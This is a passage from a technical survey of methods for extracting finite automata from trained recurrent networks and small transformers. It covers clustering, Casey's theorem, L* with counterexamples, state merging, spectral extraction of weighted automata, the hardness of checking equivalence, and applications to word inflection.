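Clusters that match the states of a grammar may not result from learning. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, examined the Reber grammar, which Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland had used in their work on clustering. He ran every string of the grammar with up to eight symbols through an untrained two-unit network with random weights. The activations formed clear clusters that corresponded to the grammar's states. He found a similar arrangement in a second-order network with random weights.

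Randomly chosen weights usually make the network's update contractive, meaning that it brings any two activations closer together. Each symbol then maps the whole space into its own smaller region. The last symbol determines the region, the second-to-last determines a smaller region inside it, and so on. In the Reber grammar the last two symbols determine the state, so when these regions don't overlap, the activations cluster by state without any training.

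For languages that need a longer memory, the clusters that appear without training don't match the language's states. For example, a network's activation might be one number that starts at 0 and updates by hₜ = hₜ₋₁/2 + xₜ/2. Its activations after the histories 01111 and 11111 are almost identical, at 30/32 and 31/32, although the first history has an even number of ones and the second an odd number. The histories 1 and 111 both have an odd number of ones, but their activations are 1/2 and 7/8. Clusters that match parity in a trained network would therefore be much better evidence of learning than clusters that match the states of the Reber grammar. For any grammar, the obvious control is to cluster the activations of the same network before training, and researchers now use untrained transformers in the same way.

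In a network that is contractive everywhere, the effect of early symbols on the activations fades, so the network cannot compute parity on long strings. A network that computes parity has to pull together activations with the same parity and keep the two parity groups apart.

### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that certain recurrent networks must cluster their activations into states. The theorem applies to networks with finitely many units and bounded activations that give the same answers as a DFA on strings of every length, even when noise of some limited size shifts the activations at each step.

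Such a network must organize its activations to match the states of the minimal DFA. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text on recurrent networks, describes each state as having its own region of activations, which doesn't overlap the others. Each region contains its boundary and has some volume, so it can't consist of isolated points. From any point in a state's region, reading a symbol moves the network into the next state's region.

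Noise answers Kolen's first objection. Suppose the network tolerates shifts of up to ε, and u and v are inequivalent histories, so that for some continuation w, exactly one of uw and vw is in the language. If their activations were within ε of each other, noise could shift the activation after u onto the one after v. The network would then give the same answer for uw and vw, and one of the answers would be wrong. The activations of inequivalent histories must therefore be more than ε apart. A bounded space has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so there are finitely many equivalence classes of histories, and by the Myhill-Nerode theorem the language has a DFA. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, repaired a technical error in the original proof that noisy networks are limited to finite-state computation.

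This also means that a fine enough grid will succeed, since a cell with a diagonal of at most ε can't contain two inequivalent histories. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues say this consequence of Casey's work shows that the grid method is consistent. This result is little help in choosing q. For an activation of eight numbers between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, the diagonal condition requires 29 intervals per number, or about 500 billion cells, although the search visits only the ones the network reaches.

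The limit on the noise matters because Gaussian noise can occasionally produce arbitrarily large jumps. Maass and Sontag prove in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with such noise cannot recognize many of the languages that DFAs can.

Many trained networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. The networks in the table above that were trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols, but 4.61% of strings of length 100. In a separate paper, Omlin and Giles (1996) attribute this kind of decline to unstable representations of the DFA's states, and they prove that one can construct second-order networks that stay correct at every length. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks can also become true finite automata through training,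 if it continues long enough. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise during training, which pushed the units toward their extreme values. The activations then formed clusters with deterministic and stable transitions, much as one would expect from Casey's theorem.

### Testing whether a network is regular

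A language is regular if some DFA recognizes it. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a test of whether a trained network accepts a regular language. They start with all the activations the network can reach and divide them into accepting and rejecting regions. They then split any region from which the same symbol leads to different regions, and repeat. If the transitions become deterministic, the resulting automaton models the network exactly on strings of any length. If the language isn't regular, the splitting never ends.

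A computer can only approximate this, so they rounded activations to a grid and compared the largest machines they obtained at two resolutions. Getting the same small machine at both resolutions suggests that the language is regular, while a machine that grows rapidly at the finer resolution suggests that it is not. Each activation in their networks consisted of only two numbers, and the networks learned the seven Tomita languages from Tomita's small training sets.

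| Target language | Epochs | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only ones | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2: repetitions of 10 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3: no odd run of ones before an odd run of zeros | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4: no 000 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4: no 000 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: even numbers of zeros and ones | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
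| 6: zeros minus ones divisible by three | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6: zeros minus ones divisible by three | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7: zeros, ones, zeros, ones | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All seven of these networks classified their training strings correctly, but five initially seemed to accept nonregular languages. Networks 4 and 6 became regular with further training, while 2, 3 and 7 were still nonregular after 10,000 epochs. For network 4, the analysis produced machines with up to 2,564 states after 371 epochs. One epoch later, after the weights had moved a distance of only 0.004, it produced the correct four-state automaton. Fitting data from a regular grammar therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is itself a finite automaton.

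Network 5 is the opposite of Kolen's random network. Its activations looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters, but splitting them by future behavior gave a seven-state automaton, a few of whose states were probably unnecessary. A distance-based clustering method could easily have missed this automaton.

Blair and Pollack describe their results as strong evidence, not proof, because a finite grid always gives a finite machine. They also don't claim the method scales. With ten numbers per activation instead of two, 200 divisions per number would give about 10²³ grid points.

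### What remains of the objection

How much Kolen's objection matters depends on what the automaton is for. Kolen grants that a network's dynamics may not matter to an engineer who extracts the automaton and discards the network. The early successes at recovering grammars are of this kind, so the objection does not undermine them. It does matter when the automaton is meant to describe the network itself. Casey's theorem resolves the objection only for networks that are robust on strings of every length, and Blair and Pollack's results show that a network can perform well on its training strings without being robust in this way.

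For other networks, a cluster is only a guess about which histories are equivalent, and we have to test it by running the network on the same continuations from several activations in the cluster. Marzouk suggests the guess should be better for smooth networks, in which reading a symbol cannot increase the distance between two activations by much, and conjectures that finite automata approximate such networks well. He also compared extraction methods on networks with 50 to 150 units trained on the Tomita languages. The grid did poorly and was very slow on the larger networks. The version of L* by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, which refines its division of the activations when a counterexample shows a mistake, was faster than both the grid and k-means and recovered the correct automaton more often.

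## Building an automaton from continuations

Researchers can use continuations to define the abstract states from the start, rather than clustering activations and then testing the clusters. They run the network on many histories, each followed by the same few continuations, and assign two histories to the same state if the network's outputs match for every continuation. The standard algorithm for this is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987.

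### Filling the observation table

L* learns the minimal DFA for an unknown regular language through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA is correct. If it isn't, the reply must include a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

The algorithm records the answers in an observation table, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Some of the histories are candidates for states. The table is closed if appending any symbol to a candidate gives a history whose row matches that of some candidate. It is consistent if any two candidates with identical rows still have identical rows after the same symbol is appended to both. Once both conditions hold, each distinct row becomes a state. Closedness ensures that every transition has a destination, and consistency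 ensures that it has only one.

For the language of strings that never contain aaa, a run goes as follows:

1. The table starts with the empty history as the only candidate and the empty continuation as the only column. The strings ε, a and b are all in the language, so their rows are identical, and L* proposes a one-state machine that accepts everything.
2. The reply is no, with the counterexample aaa. L* adds a, aa and aaa as candidates.
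3. The candidates ε and aa have the same row, but appending an a to each gives a, which is in the language, and aaa, which is not. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds the continuation a.
4. The candidates ε and a still have the same row, but appending an a to each gives a and aa, whose rows now differ. L* adds the continuation aa.
5. The table is closed and consistent. L* proposes a machine with four states, and the reply is yes.

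| History | Row with ε | Row with ε, a | Row with ε, a, aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 0 |
| aa | 1 | 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| aaa | 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| b, ab, aab | 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| aaaa, aaab | 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

The last two lines supply the remaining transitions. For example, aab has the same row as ε, so reading b after aa leads back to the initial state. The whole run needs two equivalence queries and membership queries for 19 different strings.

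L* adds a state only when continuations in the table separate it from every other state, so by the Myhill-Nerode theorem its automaton never has more states than the minimal DFA. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### Answering equivalence queries for a network

Running a trained network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because a network has no finite list of states to compare with those of the DFA. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) answers them approximately by maintaining a second automaton whose states are regions of the network's activation space. As in the grid search by Omlin and Giles, the first activation to reach a region determines its transitions. At the start, a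 single region covers the whole space.

The method explores the two automata in parallel and pairs each region with the DFA state that the same history reaches. It looks for two kinds of conflict:

- **The network and the DFA give different verdicts on a history.** That history is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
- **Two histories u and v reach the same region but different DFA states.** Since the DFA is minimal, some continuation w distinguishes those states. The method runs the network on uw and vw. If the network disagrees with the DFA on either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network itself distinguishes u from v, so the region is too large and the method splits it.

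Suppose L* has proposed the correct four-state machine for the aaa language while one region still covers the whole activation space. The activations after the empty history and after the history a both fall in this region, but the two histories reach different DFA states, which the continuation aa separates. If the network accepts aa and rejects aaa, the method splits the region to put the two activations in different regions.

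A support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side, makes the split. Each split except the first adds one region, regardless of how many numbers the activation contains. The first split instead divides the space along the ten numbers that differ most between the conflicting activations, which gives up to 1,024 regions. It creates this many because a very coarse partition could easily agree with a small but wrong DFA.

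When the exploration finds no more conflicts, the method accepts the DFA. This does not prove that the DFA matches the network, since the DFA and the partition could both be wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues can guarantee only that the DFA never has more states than the network's language requires, because each pair of its states is distinguished by strings that the network classified differently.

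On the seven Tomita languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. These were gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with two layers of 100 units. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks with up to 500 units per layer on random languages with ten states and three symbols, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. On average, the extracted DFAs agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings at every tested length, up to 1,000 symbols. Most had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155. On the same networks, extraction using a grid with two intervals per number did not finish in 1,000 seconds and often produced over 60,000 states.

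In a larger series of 54 extractions, some from LSTMs, 36 produced an automaton that recognized exactly the language the network had been trained on. One stopped too early and produced a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on strings of letters and balanced parentheses. No DFA recognizes this language, because there is no limit to how deeply parentheses can be nested. Each DFA that L* produced was correct up to a certain depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Within 400 seconds, the automata reached depth 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead of the partition, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3.

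The GRU network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the method still found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. According to Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav in the extended version of the paper (2024), Yellin and Weiss later inferred context-free grammars, which can describe unlimited nesting, from the sequence of DFAs that L* proposes.

An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses made cruder mistakes, even though it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The method took at most a few seconds per query to find that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. Random sampling found none of these errors in 400 seconds. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so they were unlikely to reveal mistakes on kinds of strings it rarely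 produced.

The method failed to describe what this network had learned instead. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states and close to chance accuracy on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time. L* does not tolerate noise, so every irregularity in a network's classifications can require more states. Weiss and colleagues often found such cases, including among networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

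### Merging the nodes of a prefix tree

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis extract an automaton without equivalence queries. They start with a machine that memorizes a sample of strings, then shrink it by merging states.

For the aaa language, the sample could consist of b, ab, aab and aaa. The prefix tree has seven nodes, one for each prefix of these strings: ε, a, b, aa, ab, aab and aaa. Each node stores the network's accept-or-reject output and its activation after that prefix. At this point the machine rejects every string outside the tree.

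Two nodes merge if they satisfy both of these conditions:

1. The network gives the same verdict at both.
2. The cosine similarity of their activations is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number that the researcher chooses.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A merged node keeps the transitions of both original nodes. If this gives it two transitions for one symbol, the researcher uses a standard procedure to convert the result into a DFA and then minimizes it.

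If the activations after b, ab and aab point in nearly the same direction as the one after ε, these four nodes merge into one. Reading b then leads from ε, a or aa back to the initial node, so the machine can handle strings of any length. It rejects a string if a transition is missing, and the result is the correct four-state automaton.

This merge test considers only the current verdict and the angle between activations, whereas continuation equivalence depends on all later verdicts. The network accepts both ε and a, so only the angle between their activations prevents a merge. If κ is too large and they merge, the result can be the same faulty machine as with clustering. That machine accepts every string, including aaa, which is in the sample and which the network rejects. Merrill and Tsilivis say the verdict condition guarantees that merging preserves the verdicts on the sample, but this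 example shows that the condition is not sufficient. In one of their tests, on Tomita's second language, κ = 0.5 produced a machine that accepted only the empty string.

They justify relying on the angle by considering saturated networks. Their networks apply tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, and larger weights push the results towards these two extremes. In the limit, each of the d numbers in an activation is exactly −1 or 1, so the network has at most 2ᵈ different activations and is a finite automaton. If two of these activations differ in even one number, their cosine similarity is at most 1 − 2/d. For d = 100 this is 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99, or κ = 0.01, merges only identical activations.

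Trained networks are only approximately saturated. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two activations that pass the test have the same saturated version if

√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε),

where ε is the largest distance between an activation and its saturated version, with both scaled to length 1. With d = 100 and κ = 0.01, ε can be at most about 0.029. They did not measure ε to choose κ in their experiments, having found that a very small κ followed by minimization was enough. Minimization matters here because equivalent histories can have different saturated activations, which the merge test would keep apart.

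They tested the method on simple recurrent networks with 100 units, trained on the seven Tomita languages, that made no errors on held-out strings. They repeated each extraction with five samples of 300 strings. For languages 1 to 6, every run gave the correct automaton. For language 7, three of the five runs did, and the average accuracy was 99.6%. A k-means baseline also succeeded on the first six languages but reached only 57% accuracy on language 7. The samples were small compared with the 100,000 strings used to train each network, and about 25 strings were enough for language 5.

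The method also revealed a change that was not visible in accuracy scores. A network trained on Tomita's sixth language classified every held-out string correctly after both 2 and 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but extraction from the later version needed far fewer strings. For the first six languages, the number of nodes left after merging, before minimization, also tended to fall during training, with some sudden jumps. The merge test stayed the same, so the falling count suggests that activations once too far apart to merge were moving closer together.

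Merrill and Tsilivis call this implicit merging. They suggest that growing weights cause it by saturating the network, but describe their explanations as speculative. Blair and Pollack had also seen two networks become finite automata only after fitting their training data.

### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

Many networks output a number for each string, such as its probability. The Hankel matrix, the complete table of histories and continuations, then contains numbers instead of verdicts. If f(w) is the output for the string w, the matrix has the entry

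H(u, v) = f(uv)

in the row for history u and the column for continuation v. For example, if f counts the a's in a string of a's and b's, part of the matrix looks like this:

| History | Continuation ε | Continuation a | Continuation aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each additional a gives a new row, so the histories form infinitely many classes, and no Moore machine can compute f. However, the row for aa is twice the row for a minus the row for ε. In general, the row for a history with n a's is n times the row for a minus (n − 1) times the row for ε. These two rows determine all the others, so the matrix has rank two.

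A weighted automaton gives every state a real-valued weight instead of being in one state at a time. It has a row vector α of initial weights, a matrix Mₓ for each symbol x, and a column vector β of final weights. Its output for a string is the product of α, the matrices for the string's symbols in order, and β.

To count a's, let the two weights be the history's entries in the columns for ε and a. The initial weights are then α = (0, 1). Reading an a has to change (0, 1) to (1, 2), then to (2, 3), and so on. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 2) makes each of these changes. Reading a b leaves the weights unchanged, so its matrix is the identity. The first weight is always the count, so the final vector β has entries 1 and 0.

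No weighted automaton with a single state could compute this function. As with predictive state representations, an automaton with r states has a Hankel matrix of rank at most r, because every row is a weighted sum of r fixed rows. Conversely, if the rank is r, r well-chosen columns can serve as core tests, and a history's entries in those columns are the weights of r states. The rank is therefore the smallest possible number of states, and, as *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) explains, it is finite if and only if some weighted automaton computes f. This result goes back to Carlyle and Paz in 1971 and Fliess in 1974.

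For the aaa language, with outputs of 1 and 0, the rank is three even though the minimal DFA has four states. The dead state's row contains only zeros, so it doesn't add to the rank.

### Spectral extraction

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, apply this theory to trained networks, using only their outputs:

1. Choose a finite set of histories and a finite set of continuations.
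2. Run the network on every combination to fill in a block H of the Hankel matrix. For each symbol x, fill in a second block Hₓ with the outputs for uxv instead of uv.
3. Choose a rank r and find a matrix P with r columns and a matrix S with r rows whose product PS is close to H.
4. Compute the automaton from α = h S⁺, β = P⁺ k and Mₓ = P⁺ Hₓ S⁺, where h is the row of H for the empty history, k is the column for the empty continuation, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse.

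If the outputs are exact and H has the same rank r as the full matrix, the resulting automaton computes f exactly. In the counting example, the two-by-two block for ε and a is enough.

With real networks, small errors raise the rank. The method therefore uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, each with a size called its singular value. For the three-by-three matrix above, the singular values are about 6.87, 0.87 and 0. If a network returned 4.1 instead of 4 in the last cell, the rank would rise to three, but the third singular value would be only about 0.017. Dropping the third part leaves a good rank-two approximation.

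Dropping the smallest parts gives the best approximation of the block H at the chosen rank, but not necessarily the best automaton with that many states. *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata* (2021) addresses this harder problem for one-letter alphabets. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2022) proposes a framework for larger alphabets, but it still requires a constructive version of the underlying theory.

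Ayache and colleagues extracted weighted automata from GRU networks trained on 48 artificial problems from a competition. The automata's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts strings, was close to the networks' on all but two problems. They also scored how closely each automaton's ranking of the five most likely next symbols matched the network's, with 1 as a perfect match. This score was above 0.8 on about 70% of the problems but fell as low as 0.44. The perplexity they used weights each string by its probability, so errors on unlikely strings barely affect it.

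Spectral extraction can also produce automata that assign negative probabilities. On one problem, the automaton with the best perplexity gave negative values to 37% of the test strings. Ayache and colleagues treat these values as practically zero. Weighted automata are harder to read than DFAs. After a given history, all the states usually have nonzero weights, some of them negative, so one cannot say which state the automaton is in.

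### Queries for networks that output numbers

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) extends L* to networks that output numbers, extracting weighted automata from them. In this version, a table is closed if every new row is approximately a weighted sum of existing rows. To search for counterexamples, the method trains a regression model to predict the automaton's weights from the network's activation. The search prioritizes strings whose predicted weights are unlike those of strings it has already examined, but it isn't guaranteed to finish.

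Okudono and colleagues tested this on LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted automata. When the training strings were uniformly random, the regression brought little benefit. Its better setting had an average squared error of 0.00044, compared with 0.00042 for a plain search through short strings that took about as long. When the training data excluded certain patterns, a version of the regression method that explored less was more accurate than the plain search. They suggest that this version wasted less computation on strings unlike any in the training data. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks.

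Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, chose to keep the automaton deterministic. They fill the table with conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the next symbol is b after the history aa. The probabilities of whole strings would not work well, because long strings all have probabilities near zero and would seem equivalent. Two rows match if their corresponding entries all differ by at most a tolerance t.

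Because this relation is not transitive, the algorithm forms provisional clusters and splits them until all pairs within a cluster match and every transition has a single destination. Weiss and colleagues considered dividing probabilities into fixed intervals, as Carrasco and colleagues later did, but thought this might unnecessarily separate nearby probabilities on either side of a border. The automata built from these clusters always give valid probabilities, and they often predicted the network's next symbols better than spectrally extracted automata did.

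### How hard equivalence is to check

All of these methods would be more reliable if one could check the final automaton against the network exactly, but no algorithm can do this for every recurrent language model with ReLU units. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) builds on a proof that such networks can simulate any computer program. A single number can store a stack of symbols as its digits in base 4, and two stacks are enough for a general-purpose computer. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

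It is also impossible in general to decide whether a DFA accepts at least one string that the network gives a weight above a given threshold. This matters for safety checks, where the DFA might describe forbidden strings.

These proofs assume unlimited precision. The numbers in a real network have a fixed number of digits, so it has finitely many possible activations. One could in principle examine them all, but in practice there are far too many. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that for ReLU language models, even limiting the comparison to a finite set of strings leaves the problem EXP-hard, meaning the time it takes grows exponentially in the worst case.

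If the network and the automaton both define valid probability distributions over strings, one can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same string. One lists strings until the remaining ones have a total probability of less than, say, 0.001 under each model. The two probabilities of any remaining string then differ by less than 0.001, so the largest difference among the listed strings is within 0.001 of the true maximum. However, the list may be extremely long. Computing the largest difference over a finite set of strings is NP-hard, which makes a fast general method very unlikely, and this result extends to LSTMs and to networks with limited precision.

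Random testing is the practical alternative. Mayr and Yovine used it in 2018 to answer the equivalence queries of L* for any type of network. If a DFA disagrees with the network on 0.5% of strings, it has less than a 1% chance of passing a test on 1,000 random strings. This guarantee applies only to the distribution used for testing. For example, almost all random strings of letters and parentheses are unbalanced, so a DFA that rejected nearly everything would probably pass.

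### Cost and reliability

| Method | Main cost | What is guaranteed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* with a partition | Search for counterexamples | No more states than the network's language requires | Too many states or no result in time if the network is irregular |
| State merging | Comparing pairs of prefixes | Merged activations have the same saturated version, if the network is saturated enough | Merges inequivalent histories if κ is too large |
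| Spectral extraction | Filling the Hankel blocks | Exact result if outputs are exact and the block has full rank | Negative probabilities, states that are hard to interpret |
| L* with a tolerance | Search for counterexamples | Valid probabilities and deterministic transitions | Clusters depend on arbitrary choices |

State merging needs the least data from the network. A sample of 300 strings of length 10 has at most 3,001 prefixes, and a recurrent network produces all their activations in 300 runs. Spectral extraction with 800 histories, 800 continuations and four symbols must fill 3.2 million cells, although many of them correspond to the same string. How long L* takes depends on what the network has learned. It took two seconds for a Tomita language, but a run for email addresses did not finish.

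The choice also depends on the purpose. L* with a partition is the best of these methods for finding mistakes, because each counterexample is a specific string that anyone can run through the network. Spectral extraction is better for building a fast substitute whose internal states nobody needs to read. Researchers can learn more about the activations from state merging, because its merges depend on them directly.

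### Transducers for word inflection

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) use extraction to build language tools. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that turns one string into another by writing output as it reads. For example, it can read the verb *run* with tags for third person, singular and present tense, and write *runs*. Transducers are fast enough for phone keyboards, but an expert needs about forty hours to write one for a language's basic inflection.

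Ginn and colleagues extract a transducer by combining clustering with the splitting step of Weiss and colleagues. They first align the letters of each input with those of its output, then train a small recurrent network to predict the output for each input symbol. An extra term in the training objective limits how much the network's update can increase the distance between activations. They group the activations with k-means, and if a cluster has conflicting transitions for the same symbol, they train a classifier to split it. Finally, they minimize the transducer.

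They compared the results with two versions of OSTIA, an older algorithm that merges the nodes of a prefix tree without using a network. The new transducers were more accurate on 21 of 22 languages, all except Swahili. The new transducers also matched expert-written ones for Cebuano and Tajik, with 86.5% and 93.8% of test words correct, but were far behind for Ingrian, with 44% correct compared with 93%.

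The method was less successful at predicting pronunciation, with accuracies from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. One reason is that the network reads from left to right and has to choose a sound for the *c* in *cat* or *cent* before it reaches the next letter. Delaying the output by one letter would help, as would combining a left-to-right machine with a right-to-left one. The method modernized historical spellings better than both versions of OSTIA in four of seven languages.

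The extracted transducers were also much larger than the handwritten ones. The one for Cebuano had 280 states, while the expert's equally accurate version had 30. The extra states matter little on a phone keyboard, but they would make the transducer a poor explanation of how Cebuano words inflect.

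## Extracting automata from transformers

Most of the methods so far rely on a recurrent network's update function, which transformers lack. Researchers have still extracted automata from small transformers, either by rerunning the transformer on the whole history each time it gets longer or by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer.

### Why the last activation is not enough

An attention layer computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. At position n, its output is

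Σᵢ vᵢ exp(qₙ · kᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(qₙ · kᵢ),

where both sums run over positions 1 to n. The query comes from the current position, while the keys and values come from every position so far. Programs that run transformers store the keys and values in a key-value cache, because all later positions will need them again.

A transformer's key-value cache is a complete state in the sense of automata theory. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes each step of a transformer as a function that takes the cache and the next symbol and returns a new cache and a last-layer activation. However, the new cache is the old one with more keys and values appended, so histories of different lengths never have the same cache, and an automaton with caches as states could never return to an earlier state.

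The last-layer activation at the current position has a fixed size, but it can leave out information the transformer needs at later positions. Suppose a transformer has to output 1 whenever the latest symbol equals the first one. After both 00 and 11 the output is 1, and the last-layer activation might record only that the symbols match. If the next symbol is 0, the output should be 1 for 000 and 0 for 110. The transformer can get both right by looking up the first symbol again. In that case, the same activation followed by the same symbol leads to two different activations, so no fixed function can compute the next activation from the current one and the next symbol.

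In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer together with a small second network that predicts the next last-layer activation from the current one and the next symbol. Training penalizes the second network's errors, which pushes the transformer toward activations that can be predicted this way. They prove that if these predictions and the next-symbol probabilities are both exact, the current last-layer activation is enough to compute the probability of any continuation, because one can read off the next symbol's probabilities, use the second network to get the activation after any symbol, and repeat.

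Sufficiency doesn't imply merging, since an activation that recorded the entire history would also meet both conditions. One experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, a standard transformer continued them identically in 65% of cases, and one trained with the extra objective did so in 71%.

Another option would be to shrink the cache itself. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso, 2026) shows that once attention can pick out individual tokens sharply, no compression method that lacks information about future queries can uniformly beat random sampling, however redundant the cache is.

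### Moore machines from queries

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's version of L*. The method divides the space of last-layer activations, taken just before the linear map that produces the output, into regions. To find which region a symbol leads to, it appends the symbol to a history of earlier symbols and runs the transformer on the whole string, so it doesn't need a function from one activation to the next.

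They extract Moore machines instead of DFAs because researchers train transformers on formal languages in several ways. A network may have to output the automaton's current state, whether the string so far is accepted, or the set of symbols that could come next. Each task labels the same states differently.

The networks had one layer, four attention heads and a residual stream of 16 numbers. Adriaensen and Maene trained three networks per language on 10,000 strings of length 32 and tested them on strings of length 100. The table gives average accuracy on the last ten positions. A dead state, which Adriaensen and Maene call a garbage state, is a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave.

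| Language | Dead state? | Accuracy, trained on all kinds of strings | Accuracy, trained on accepted strings only | Agreement of extracted machine with network, accepted strings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 1 | Yes | 65.0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Only ones | Yes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Repetitions of 01 | Yes | 99.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced, depth at most 2 | Yes | 100% | 0% | 62.1% |
| Walk on two squares | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
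| Walk on three squares | No | 95.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Odd number of ones | No | 45.8% | 47.1% | 51.7% |

With all kinds of strings in the training data, the method recovered the exact target machine in every run for five of the seven languages. The networks in these runs had to output the automaton's state, which is the easiest case for extraction because the last activation must contain the state. A network that outputs only accept or reject could give two inequivalent histories the same last-layer activation, as in the first-symbol example, and then no division of the activation space could separate them.

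The parity results show a different weakness. In two of three runs, the method returned the correct parity automaton in under a quarter of a second, but the networks made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and were close to chance at length 100. The search for conflicts starts with the shortest strings and stopped before it reached the networks' mistakes, so the extracted automata described the networks only on short strings.

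Training only on accepted strings had a large effect on every language with a dead state. Every prefix of an accepted string can still lead to acceptance, so the training data contained no history that belongs in the dead state. For three of the four languages, the extracted machines were the target automata without that state. For the language of only ones, this leaves a single state that accepts every string. Languages without a dead state were unaffected. Adriaensen and Maene note that this setup resembles the training of language models, which also learn from text without counterexamples.

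A common measure called sequence accuracy can hide this gap. The network predicts which symbols may come next at each position, and it counts as accepting a string if it predicted every symbol to be valid and allows the string to end after the last one. After the first invalid symbol, its later predictions no longer matter.

A machine for walks on two squares can therefore get a perfect score on repetitions of 01. It starts on the left square, where 0 moves it right and 1 leaves it in place. On the right square, 1 moves it left and 0 leaves it in place. If its labels allow only 0 or the end of the string on the left, and only 1 on the right, it correctly rejects 011 at the last symbol. But that symbol leaves it on the left square, where it predicts that 0 may follow or the string may end. It therefore treats 011 as equivalent to 01, even though no continuation of 011 is valid in the target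 language.

### Recurrent imitations

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained BERT, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other, to accept or reject strings. BERT classifies each string using the last-layer activation at a special marker at the start of the input. They then trained a recurrent network to produce the same classification and a similar activation at the end of each string, and used the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract an automaton from this network rather than directly from BERT. They describe the automaton's transitions as a simulation because the transformer itself has none.

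| Language | Transformer agrees with language | Recurrent network agrees with transformer | DFA agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 (no 000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

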